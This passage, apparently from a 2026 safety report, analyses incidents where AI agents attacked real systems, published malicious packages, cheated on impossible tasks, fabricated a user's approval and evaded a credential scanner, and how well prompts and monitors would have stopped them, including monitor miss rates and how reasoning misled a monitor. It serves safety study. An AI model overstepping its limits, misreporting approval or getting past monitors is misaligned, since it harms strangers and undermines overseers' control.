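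A limit also works better if the agent doesn't have to judge a difficult fact before applying it. Anthropic's researchers asked the internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed against real targets. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing its plan. A rule against attacking real systems would probably have achieved little here, since the model already said it wouldn't attack them. An agent can check whether an address is on a list much more easily than whether the machine behind it is real.

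### Notices about permission

Opus 4.7 rarely considered whether it was allowed to attack the real company it had found. When researchers replayed key moments of the run, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. They then tested whether adding a notice to the transcript would change what it did:

| Text added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any contact with the target |
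|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner on the site denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record, a further sign that the company was real, made no clear difference. The researchers expected this because the model had already identified the company as real. The banner reduced the more serious actions by about 90% and reading by a little more than half. Some of that reading was of public pages, which is harmless.

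The operator's note worked better than the banner, but it also came from the person in charge of the task, was worded more forcefully, and appeared in a user message rather than in a tool's output. Attackers sometimes hide commands in web pages, so developers want their models to be wary of instructions in tool output. A model may therefore give less weight to a banner, even a genuine one.

The zero is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages in the table are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, a true contact rate of 6% would still produce no contact about one time in 20.

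A more serious limitation is that the researchers already knew which company the model would find. An evaluator writing a prompt in advance can't name a company that nobody expects the agent to come across, and would have to rely on a general line about scope. That line would have appeared about 1,800 actions before Opus 4.7 found the company.

### Reminders in the middle of a run

Anthropic tested whether an instruction's influence on Mythos 5 changes as the model keeps working. The researchers added a user message to transcripts in which the model had taken harmful actions, then restarted the model near those actions. The message limited the model to the "hosts, services, and accounts explicitly named" in its task and told it not to interact with any other system. The researchers varied how many turns the model had taken since the message.

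| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes this decline to the momentum effect, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents that it analysed in depth.

These figures make it tempting to repeat the scope every four turns. In each cycle, the agent would act once with the reminder fresh and then with it one, two and three turns old. Multiplying its chances of carrying on each time gives

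$$0.10 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 \times 0.60 \approx 0.015,$$

so more than 98% of runs would seem to stop within four turns. But this multiplication is not valid, because each figure comes from a separate set of replays and not from successive turns of one run. An agent that carries on straight after a reminder has probably found a reason to, such as deciding that the other hosts are part of its task, and it will still have that reason on the next turn. In the extreme case, the same 10% of runs would ignore every reminder, and repeating it would add nothing.

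The falling percentages may also exaggerate how quickly a reminder wears off. The turns between the reminder and the restart seem to come from the original run, in which the model got no reminder. If so, the edited transcript shows an agent that had read the rule and ignored it for up to three turns. In a live session, if the 90% figure held, most runs would have stopped before building up that history. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves once it has started breaking a rule, but little about how quickly a rule loses its effect while the agent is still obeying it.

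"Reminder" is also a slightly misleading word, because the original prompt had not stated any scope and the model was reading this limit for the first time. Repeating the line every four turns through a run of 1,881 actions would mean about 470 copies, and nobody knows whether the hundredth would work as well as the first. A user message in the middle of an unattended run may suggest that somebody is watching, which could account for part of the effect. A comparison with a neutral message, such as "carry on with the task", would help separate the effect of the limit from the effect of seeming to be watched.

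The shape of the decline is also uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of five, so each could come from as few as 20 replays. With so few, the differences between 55%, 45% and 40% could easily be chance, though the drop from 90% to 55% would be harder to explain that way. The figures stop at three turns, so the effect might later level off at around 40% or disappear.

The results support putting a reminder immediately before a risky action instead of on a fixed schedule. They also show that an older reminder is better than none. To choose a schedule, a developer would have to run whole tasks with reminders at different intervals, then count how often the agent broke its limits and how often it abandoned legitimate work.

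Anthropic ran simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the model correctly believed the environment was simulated, so the figure does not estimate how often it would do this in ordinary use. But the result suggests that stating the scope would not be enough to make Mythos 5 safe when a task has no legitimate solution.

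### Instructions that fade over a long session

While using its long-running model internally, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. It reported in July 2026 that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI published no figures, so it is unclear how long a session has to be before this matters or how much the training helped.

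An agent could fail to "remember" a rule for several reasons. If the summary written at compaction omits the rule, the agent can no longer read it. The harness can prevent this by copying the developer's limits word for word into the text after each summary. The rule may also still be in the context but have less influence as reasoning and tool output pile up after it. Extra training or a well-placed reminder might help in that case.

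The agent may also find a newer instruction that conflicts with the old one. This seems to have happened when OpenAI's model submitted its speedrun results on GitHub, and repeating "post only to Slack" might not have prevented the submission. A clearer prompt would have added that the limit applies even if the contest's instructions differ.

The decline in Anthropic's experiment is probably a different effect from the one OpenAI describes. It appeared within one to three turns, when the reminder was still close to the end of the text, so length alone probably doesn't explain it. Training a model to recall old instructions might not help much when an agent remembers the rule and has already begun to act against it.

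### Permission to give up

Two of Anthropic's agents, the internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, searched for other machines after losing their target. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that a challenge is solvable in principle. This sensible check might not have caught either case, because both tasks became impossible only after the agent had started.

An agent whose task has become impossible needs a way to stop. When the research model could end the session with a command and was told there would be no penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. It was allowed to use the command only if it believed that a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification. When the replay started later, at a point where the model had been considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten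 turns only 40% of the time.

Momentum could explain the difference, since the model had spent over 100 actions searching between the two points. But by then it had also found an apparently huge network that might contain the flag, so it may no longer have believed the task was impossible. Permission to stop whenever a target stops responding would apply whether or not the agent expected to find another.

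Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real. The 100% figure is weak evidence of this, because the model quit before it had found any other systems. It is better evidence that the model would accept failure when the operator allowed it to. The researchers introduced the command, the demand for a justification and the promise of no penalty together, so they can't tell which of these mattered.

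An agent that is given a way to exit a task may also use it to avoid tasks that are merely hard. Anthropic sorted the episodes of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found that 18.6% involved a manufactured excuse to give up. In one example, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible. Asking the agent to justify an exit gives staff something to check. The exit command also has to work, which it did not for Opus 4.6.

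### Instructions not to cheat

Developers can measure how well a written rule works by giving a model tasks that it cannot complete honestly. The right response is to report failure, so any apparent success is a sign of cheating. Anthropic has run such tests with and without an instruction against it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the share of attempts in which the model cheated:

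| Impossible tasks | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction nearly halved cheating by Mythos Preview on the coding tasks and cut it by about 70% on the computer tasks. It had a smaller effect on Opus 4.6 on the coding tasks, and on the computer tasks Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it. That rise may be chance, or the instruction may have drawn the model's attention to ways of cheating. A developer can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

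Anthropic had reported a similar result in May 2025, writing that simple prompts could dramatically reduce this kind of cheating in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 but often failed with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The passage appears in a forum thread for users of the Lean proof assistant, where Singh (2025) commented on it. Anthropic (2025) later corrected the figures for one of the tests, Claude Code Impossible Tasks, in the system card that reports its testing of the two newer models.

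Sometimes the rule itself is too loose. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as an airline's customer service agent, the model got round the company's policy to help a customer, but stopped doing so when the policy was worded more explicitly. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi regards the model's conduct as aligned as long as nobody had explicitly told it to obey the spirit of the rules. That seems fair for an airline ticket, but an operator who relies on an agent to infer the spirit of the rules in a security exercise is taking a much bigger risk.

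More recent models seem to respect explicit limits better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than previously released Claude models. But Anthropic also found rare cases, while monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, in which the model worked around a restriction to finish a task. In one, the software required a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written.

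Anthropic found this type of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A long session contains many completions, so the share of sessions affected could be higher. The invented quotation also shows a flaw that better wording can't fix. If the agent reports whether the user has approved, the rule depends entirely on the agent's honesty, so the software would have to get the approval directly from the user.

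### Missing instructions or weak ones

These results fit two views of the incidents. One is that the prompts were the main problem. Anthropic's agents had no stated scope, a false description of their network and, in at least one case, no working way to quit. Adding a sentence or two changed their behaviour a great deal in the replays. Anthropic describes a milder case in the same system card. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic concluded that models without proper instructions about a task's boundaries will use whatever tools they have, sometimes in surprising ways.

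The other view is that prompts are a weak control however well people write them. OpenAI's long-running model broke a clear instruction about where to post. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, then reasoned its way into continuing. Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding tasks when it was instructed not to cheat.

The first view is a good account of what the evaluators did wrong. A scope statement costs almost nothing, and leaving it out of a hacking exercise was careless. But the second is a better guide to how much protection the statement would give. In the July review of about 141,000 runs, Anthropic found six that had attacked real systems, four of them by Opus 4.7. Assume, generously, that a line about scope would have stopped each with a probability of 90%, and that the runs were independent. The chance that at least one would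 still have gone ahead is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%.$$

That would be much better than six, but still a poor result for an exercise in which a single failure can reach strangers' computers.

Software outside the agent can also enforce a written limit. Anthropic wants evaluators to give the scope of each exercise to a monitor that follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works. If the agent tries to contact a machine outside that scope, the monitor can end the run, even if the agent has concluded that the machine is part of the exercise.

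## Monitors that interrupt an agent at work

A blocking monitor has to decide while the agent waits. False alarms stop people's work, and people who get too many will want to switch the monitor off. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several such monitors, which differ mainly in how much text they process and what happens after they flag something.

### Why checking single actions is not enough

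Most controls on AI assistants apply to one action at a time. As OpenAI describes them, the software blocks forbidden actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. This works when the harm lies in a single step, such as deleting a database, but not when it comes from a combination of steps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an agent that installs a package, looks up a credential and makes an outbound request. Programmers routinely do each of these things, but together they can amount to a break-in. During internal use, OpenAI's long-running model got round a credential scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable.

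A monitor that reads the whole session can consider what the actions are leading to. It can also compare the latest action with an instruction the user gave hours earlier. The drawback is the amount of reading. Suppose each action adds the same amount of text, and the monitor rereads everything after each one. After $n$ actions it has read

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

actions' worth of text. For a session of 1,881 actions, the length of Mythos 5's PyPI run, that is about 941 times the length of the session. Reading only after every 50 actions cuts this to about 19 times, but the agent can then do a lot of damage between checks. A developer can save much of the cost by storing the computation for text the monitor has already read. Giving the monitor a summary is cheaper still, though the summary may leave out the step that mattered.

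### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI built its trajectory monitor after it paused internal access to the long-running model. The monitor checks the whole session as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When it finds one, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect a long session, including the monitor's interventions.

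Pausing suits an agent that works for days, because the agent keeps its progress. A false alarm delays the work until the user responds, which could take a whole night if the user is asleep.

Users know what they asked for, so if the decision is left to them, they can say whether they wanted an agent to post something on GitHub before it does. But the user also wants the task finished, and may not know whether the agent should be exploring a shared server. A security team would be better placed to judge that, but OpenAI didn't say in its July account whether one also gets the alert. Expert staff can also decide badly, as OpenAI's did in June when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

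OpenAI says the first version of its safeguards was deliberately conservative, and that it has since tuned them to interrupt less often without weakening them. That requires the monitor to get better at distinguishing good sessions from bad ones. OpenAI has not published how often the monitor paused a session or how often users overruled it. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but only a limited group was using the model, and OpenAI might not have noticed a circumvention that the monitor missed.

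### Anthropic's classifier for sandbox escapes

In August 2026 Anthropic deployed a stricter monitor for its evaluations. Anthropic describes it as a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task so the agent can't try again, and alerts a person.

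An evaluation can tolerate false alarms better than a programmer can, because nobody is waiting for the result of a single run and evaluators repeat these exercises many times. Frequent false alarms would still distort the results. If the classifier ended the runs in which the model was most inventive, the model would look less capable than it is.

Anthropic could have monitored its cyber evaluations with two systems it already ran: the cyber classifiers in its public products, and auto mode, which checks the actions of its coding agent. It used neither because they flag too often. The cyber classifiers can end a session after a single flagged turn, and a capture-the-flag exercise starts with a request to hack, so they would stop the exercise before the agent had done anything.

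Most of these evaluations had no live check on whether the agent was attacking the right target. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which was wrong in the July incidents. The new classifier is more useful in a hacking exercise because it checks whether the agent has left the place where it is allowed to hack, not whether it is hacking. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents.

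Some evaluations need internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute's did in July. A working connection isn't a warning sign in these evaluations, so the monitor needs information about which targets are in scope. Anthropic hasn't claimed to have solved this problem, but says it will work with outside evaluators to determine whether it can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope.

Anthropic modified the classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it, but has not said how. Training could make unrecognised escapes more common if they lead to a solved task and full reward while escapes the classifier recognises earn nothing.

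A developer could discard flagged sessions from training, so that a flag neither rewards nor penalises the model. But an escape the classifier missed could still earn a reward, so the developer would also have to fix the tasks that make escaping worthwhile. At the end of August, most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed with the classifier in its higher-risk environments. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

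### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode is part of a public product, so it has to let ordinary programming continue. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and file change unless they turned off all checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the new mode as a middle option, in which a classifier looks for destructive actions before each tool call runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier judges. The agent can read and search files without this check because doing so changes nothing. It can also make edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control, and take actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The classifier judges other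 actions, including most shell commands, web requests and launching further agents.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in that account, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the tools' output, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

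OpenAI, by contrast, recommends reading the chain of thought. When Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

A monitor that reads reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless, while auto mode can catch a model that hides its intent but then does something forbidden. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitors, which is a good argument for having at least one monitor that never sees the reasoning. The drawback is that auto mode's classifier lacks context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Anthropic has since given it some context, such as whether a code repository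 is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The session continues until there are three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, when auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead.

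For example, in a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no with a single token and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, which reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both on its employees' real tool calls, on real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and on invented attempts to steal data:

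| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. That is a reasonable trade for a programmer who would otherwise turn the checks off. The first stage alone might be better for an agent with access to something irreplaceable.

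The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude anything nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

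A harder test from outside Anthropic gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios, which varied factors such as how much a command could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). BestHub says this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. The 81% is still relevant to anyone relying on auto mode for vague requests.

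The summary also gives a miss rate of 70.3% for the actions that reached the classifier. Combined with the counts, this implies that the classifier wrongly allowed 64 of the 115 missed actions and that the other 51 never reached it. A better classifier would not have stopped those 51, which presumably fell into the categories that auto mode allows automatically, such as edits inside the project folder.

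### Users who approve by habit

Anthropic's case for auto mode depends on how well people review permission requests themselves. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that they accepted 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

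A controlled study gives better evidence. A research company hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so combining human review with auto mode would have been barely safer than auto mode alone.

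The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may check more carefully when their own data is at risk. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, which gave the classifier an advantage because its main weakness is judging what the user agreed to. But the testers' attention faded during a session, as other users' attention probably does too. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

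Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

Users' habits also affect how well OpenAI's trajectory monitor works, because it too leaves the decision to the user. People do pay attention to some requests. For example, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay similar attention to a monitor that pauses a session rarely and usually for a good reason, but if it constantly raises false alarms, they will get used to clicking "continue". Tuning a monitor to interrupt less can therefore make it safer, even if its recall drops slightly.

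Users who tire of approving requests also remove the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have created a standing permission for shell commands. Auto mode adds a safeguard for users who had turned off all the checks. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

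### What interruptions cost

Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds low, but it applies to each action. If every false alarm ended the session, and false alarms were independent, half of all harmless sessions would end by about the 173rd action. Only about one in 1,900 would reach 1,881 actions:

$$0.996^{1881} \approx 0.0005.$$

For 99% of such sessions to finish, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 187,000 actions. False alarms cluster in certain tasks, so some sessions would have fewer than this rate implies and others more. Even so, it would hardly be practical for a general programming monitor to end a session at the first flag. Under auto mode's rules, the same long session would have seven or eight false refusals and would usually continue.

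The disadvantage of letting the agent continue is that it can try again. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once in three attempts about 43% of the time, and in 20 attempts about 98% of the time. The real chance is lower if the agent repeats much the same action, because the classifier would probably refuse it again, and higher if the agent uses the stated reason to find an action the classifier will miss. Returning the reason can therefore help an agent that is determined to get past the classifier, as well as one that has made a mistake.

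Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its newest monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Auto mode adds a small number of tokens to each tool call, and Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for them in August. Neither company reports how many seconds of delay its monitoring adds, but auto mode's two stages limit the delay because most actions need only a one-token answer.

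### How much work live monitors cover

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without auto-review, a Codex option similar to auto mode. With auto-review on, another model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and blocks risky calls or asks the user about them.

OpenAI has described its earlier monitoring of research in two slightly different ways. On 18 August it said the monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs of its frontier models. Eight days later, in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, it said the monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. By either account, many training and evaluation runs in which a model had tools went unmonitored.

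OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools, because that model may have critical hacking abilities. The company aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools, and was still extending the system in late August.

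Much of this new monitoring responds more slowly than a blocking monitor. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the reasoning, the actions and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

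That rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run in June. But the two steps together can take an hour, longer than Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI. OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered an alert, but had not finished it by 26 August.

Anthropic uses live monitoring in its internal cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, and auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company. Partners who run evaluations must supply the monitor themselves, and Anthropic has not said how it checks that they do.

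Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable accounts of live monitors on their own agents. A Google DeepMind research plan proposes monitoring as a second line of defence in case a model is misaligned. The plan doesn't include error rates for a working system or the share of the company's own agent use that such a system covers.

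## Testing new monitors on past incidents

A developer that builds a monitor after an incident will want to know whether it would have stopped that incident. A simple test is to run the monitor over the transcript and record which actions it flags. The transcript never changes, so the developer can repeat the test exactly and compare several monitors. But the test can't show how the agent would have reacted to the monitor. If the monitor would have blocked action 70, the agent might have acted differently from then on, but the developer still scores the monitor on the recorded actions.

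Alternatively, the developer can replay the incident by rebuilding the environment and running the model again with the monitor switched on. The model may stop when the monitor blocks it, try something else, or never misbehave. A replay is closer to real use, but it takes more work and the result can differ each time.

OpenAI described a replay in July 2026. Anthropic's results, from September, come mostly from fixed transcripts.

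### OpenAI's replay

Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it turned on the new safeguards and reran a small set of environments from internal use in which the model had previously misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that it judged all the misses to be low-severity.

OpenAI doesn't say how many environments it used, what share of the bad actions it caught, or how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work. It warns that a replay won't always repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's output is partly random and the rebuilt environment is imperfect. OpenAI also trained the model further before restoring access, and doesn't say whether the replay used that version.

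Suppose a developer replays ten environments and the model misbehaves again in five. If the monitor catches four of those five, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be between 28% and 99%. The other five replays don't count in the monitor's favour, since there was no misbehaviour to catch. Running each environment many times, with the monitor on and off, would give a much better estimate.

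OpenAI gives three examples of misses. In one, the model started a second agent session with its permission checks off, which the job didn't require. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried, without a good reason, to enter other employees' machines, but failed. In the third, every command was hanging, and the model issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

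OpenAI's label "low-severity" fits what happened in these cases better than what the model attempted. The second case resembles the start of the internal research model's break-in at Anthropic, where a machine was also missing. A monitor has to flag an action or let it through before anyone knows whether it will work, so it would be fairer to grade a miss by what the action would have done if it had succeeded. By that standard, the third miss looks worse than low-severity.

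### Three incidents and three kinds of monitor

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of three of its four cyber incidents, leaving out the one with the early version of Opus 4.6. The monitors included auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run; the cyber classifiers, which block hacking in public products; and the offline monitor, which reads transcripts of internal use.

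| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | denied 66% of actions | denied 55% | denied 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | flagged over 40% of turns | over 40% | over 40% |
| Offline monitor, with the chain of thought | flagged about 1% of actions | about 50% during the attack | flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the chain of thought | about 50% | not reported | would probably have missed it |

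The cyber classifiers seem to do best. Anthropic tested the versions shipped with Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

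Since one flag can end a session, these classifiers would have prevented the incidents by stopping the evaluations themselves. If they had stopped all 141,006 runs in the July review to prevent the six that attacked real systems, their precision would have been about 0.004%. The result is more useful as evidence about misuse, because it supports Anthropic's conclusion that a person would find it very difficult to carry out such an attack with a public model protected by these classifiers.

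Auto mode judges individual actions, so its results are more relevant, but the percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 55% covers the whole session or only the attack on the real company. Opus 4.7 aimed about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions at the target it was supposed to attack. If the 55% covers the whole session, more than three-quarters of the denials were for hacking that the exercise allowed. If it covers only the attack on the real company, auto mode was much more selective.

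Anthropic suggests that auto mode denied so little in the third case because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Without a list of the machines in scope, a monitor has little basis for distinguishing a permitted break-in from an unauthorised one.

### From blocked actions to prevented incidents

A monitor that denies 66% of actions doesn't necessarily prevent 66% of incidents. Suppose it blocks each harmful action with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attack needs $k$ actions that must all succeed. If the agent gives up at the first block, the attack succeeds with probability

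$$(1-p)^k.$$

If a monitor independently catches each step of an attack with probability $p = 7\%$, a ten-step attack succeeds about 48% of the time and a 50-step attack about 3% of the time. Even a weak monitor could then stop most long attacks.

An agent that keeps trying is a different matter, especially if the harm depends on one decisive step. Mythos 5 published three versions of its malicious package. If a monitor blocked each upload with a probability of 66%, the chance that at least one got through would be

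$$1 - 0.66^3 \approx 71\%.$$

Real decisions aren't independent, but the calculations show how much depends on what the agent would do after being blocked, which a fixed transcript doesn't record.

Anthropic therefore ran a limited number of reruns starting from the points where auto mode would have blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to exploring, without choosing a new victim. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a block, though auto mode would have blocked few of its actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block with a similar action, which auto mode then blocked too. Anthropic saw only simple variations on the blocked actions and believes auto mode would have broadly succeeded, but it did too few reruns to estimate how often Mythos 5 would have got past the blocks.

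Auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, also restricts how long an agent can keep trying. If refusals came at random, an agent with 66% of its actions refused would reach three in a row after about seven actions on average, and one with 55% refused after about 11. At 7%, it would take more than 3,000 actions, which is more than any of these sessions contained.

Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped only two of the three incidents, but the limit of 20 refusals makes this less certain. The outcome for the internal research model depends on when the refusals occurred, which the 7% refusal rate doesn't show. If they were spread evenly, the model would have reached the limit after about 290 actions, while it was still working on its proper target, and auto mode would have prevented the attack by cutting short a legitimate exercise. If they started only with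 the break-ins, which took about 260 actions, there would have been around 18, just short of the limit.

The timing of a block matters too. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), an account of an outside test of that monitor, Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when it runs or publishes it. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of actions trying to register email accounts before it could upload anything. Blocking those attempts would have given a monitor many chances to stop Mythos 5, but would also have interrupted harmless agents that needed an account. Waiting for the upload would have raised fewer false alarms but left far fewer chances to stop it.

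### Reasoning that informs a monitor and reasoning that persuades it

With the chain of thought included, the offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, or roughly 19 out of 1,881, in a session in which the model attacked real companies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that an earlier version of this monitor also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. By that comparison, the session's flag rate was no higher than normal, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

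The rate rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The difference would matter for traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If each action were one request, that sample would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the 19 flagged actions. With 940 flagged actions, the chance would have been about 85%, although the flags would still have had to pass the second-stage filter.

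The monitor had treated Mythos 5's claims that the internet was simulated as true and classified the activity as permitted. Without the passages containing those claims, it had to assess the agent's actions, such as publishing malicious code and using a stranger's credentials.

The internal research model's tool calls showed an agent scanning addresses and trying passwords, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. Little in them showed that the machines belonged to outsiders. The monitor caught the incident because the model eventually recognised a real company and wrote about the harm. Anthropic thinks the monitor would otherwise have missed the attack. The model wrote this about 200 actions after the main break-ins, which is soon enough for an offline monitor but too late for one meant to block them.

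Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes earlier tests of a simpler case, in which agents had secret instructions to do harm through planted sabotage tasks. Monitors that could read the agents' private reasoning detected their plans almost perfectly. Mythos 5's reasoning also contained its plan, but it included an argument that nobody would get hurt.

A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of what an agent is trying to do than of whether its surroundings are real. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the chain of thought and once without it, and review any action that either run flags. That would probably have caught all three incidents. If each run wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, the two together would wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how many of the same actions they both flagged.

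Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor without reasoning, so the jump to 50% could be partly because it flags a lot of ordinary hacking. The internal research model's transcript suggests otherwise, since that was also a hacking exercise and the monitor found nothing wrong in its tool calls, but this is only one transcript. Anthropic says it will make its offline monitoring harder to mislead. Meanwhile, it runs an additional classifier on its internal use of the models, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

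### Known cases and new ones

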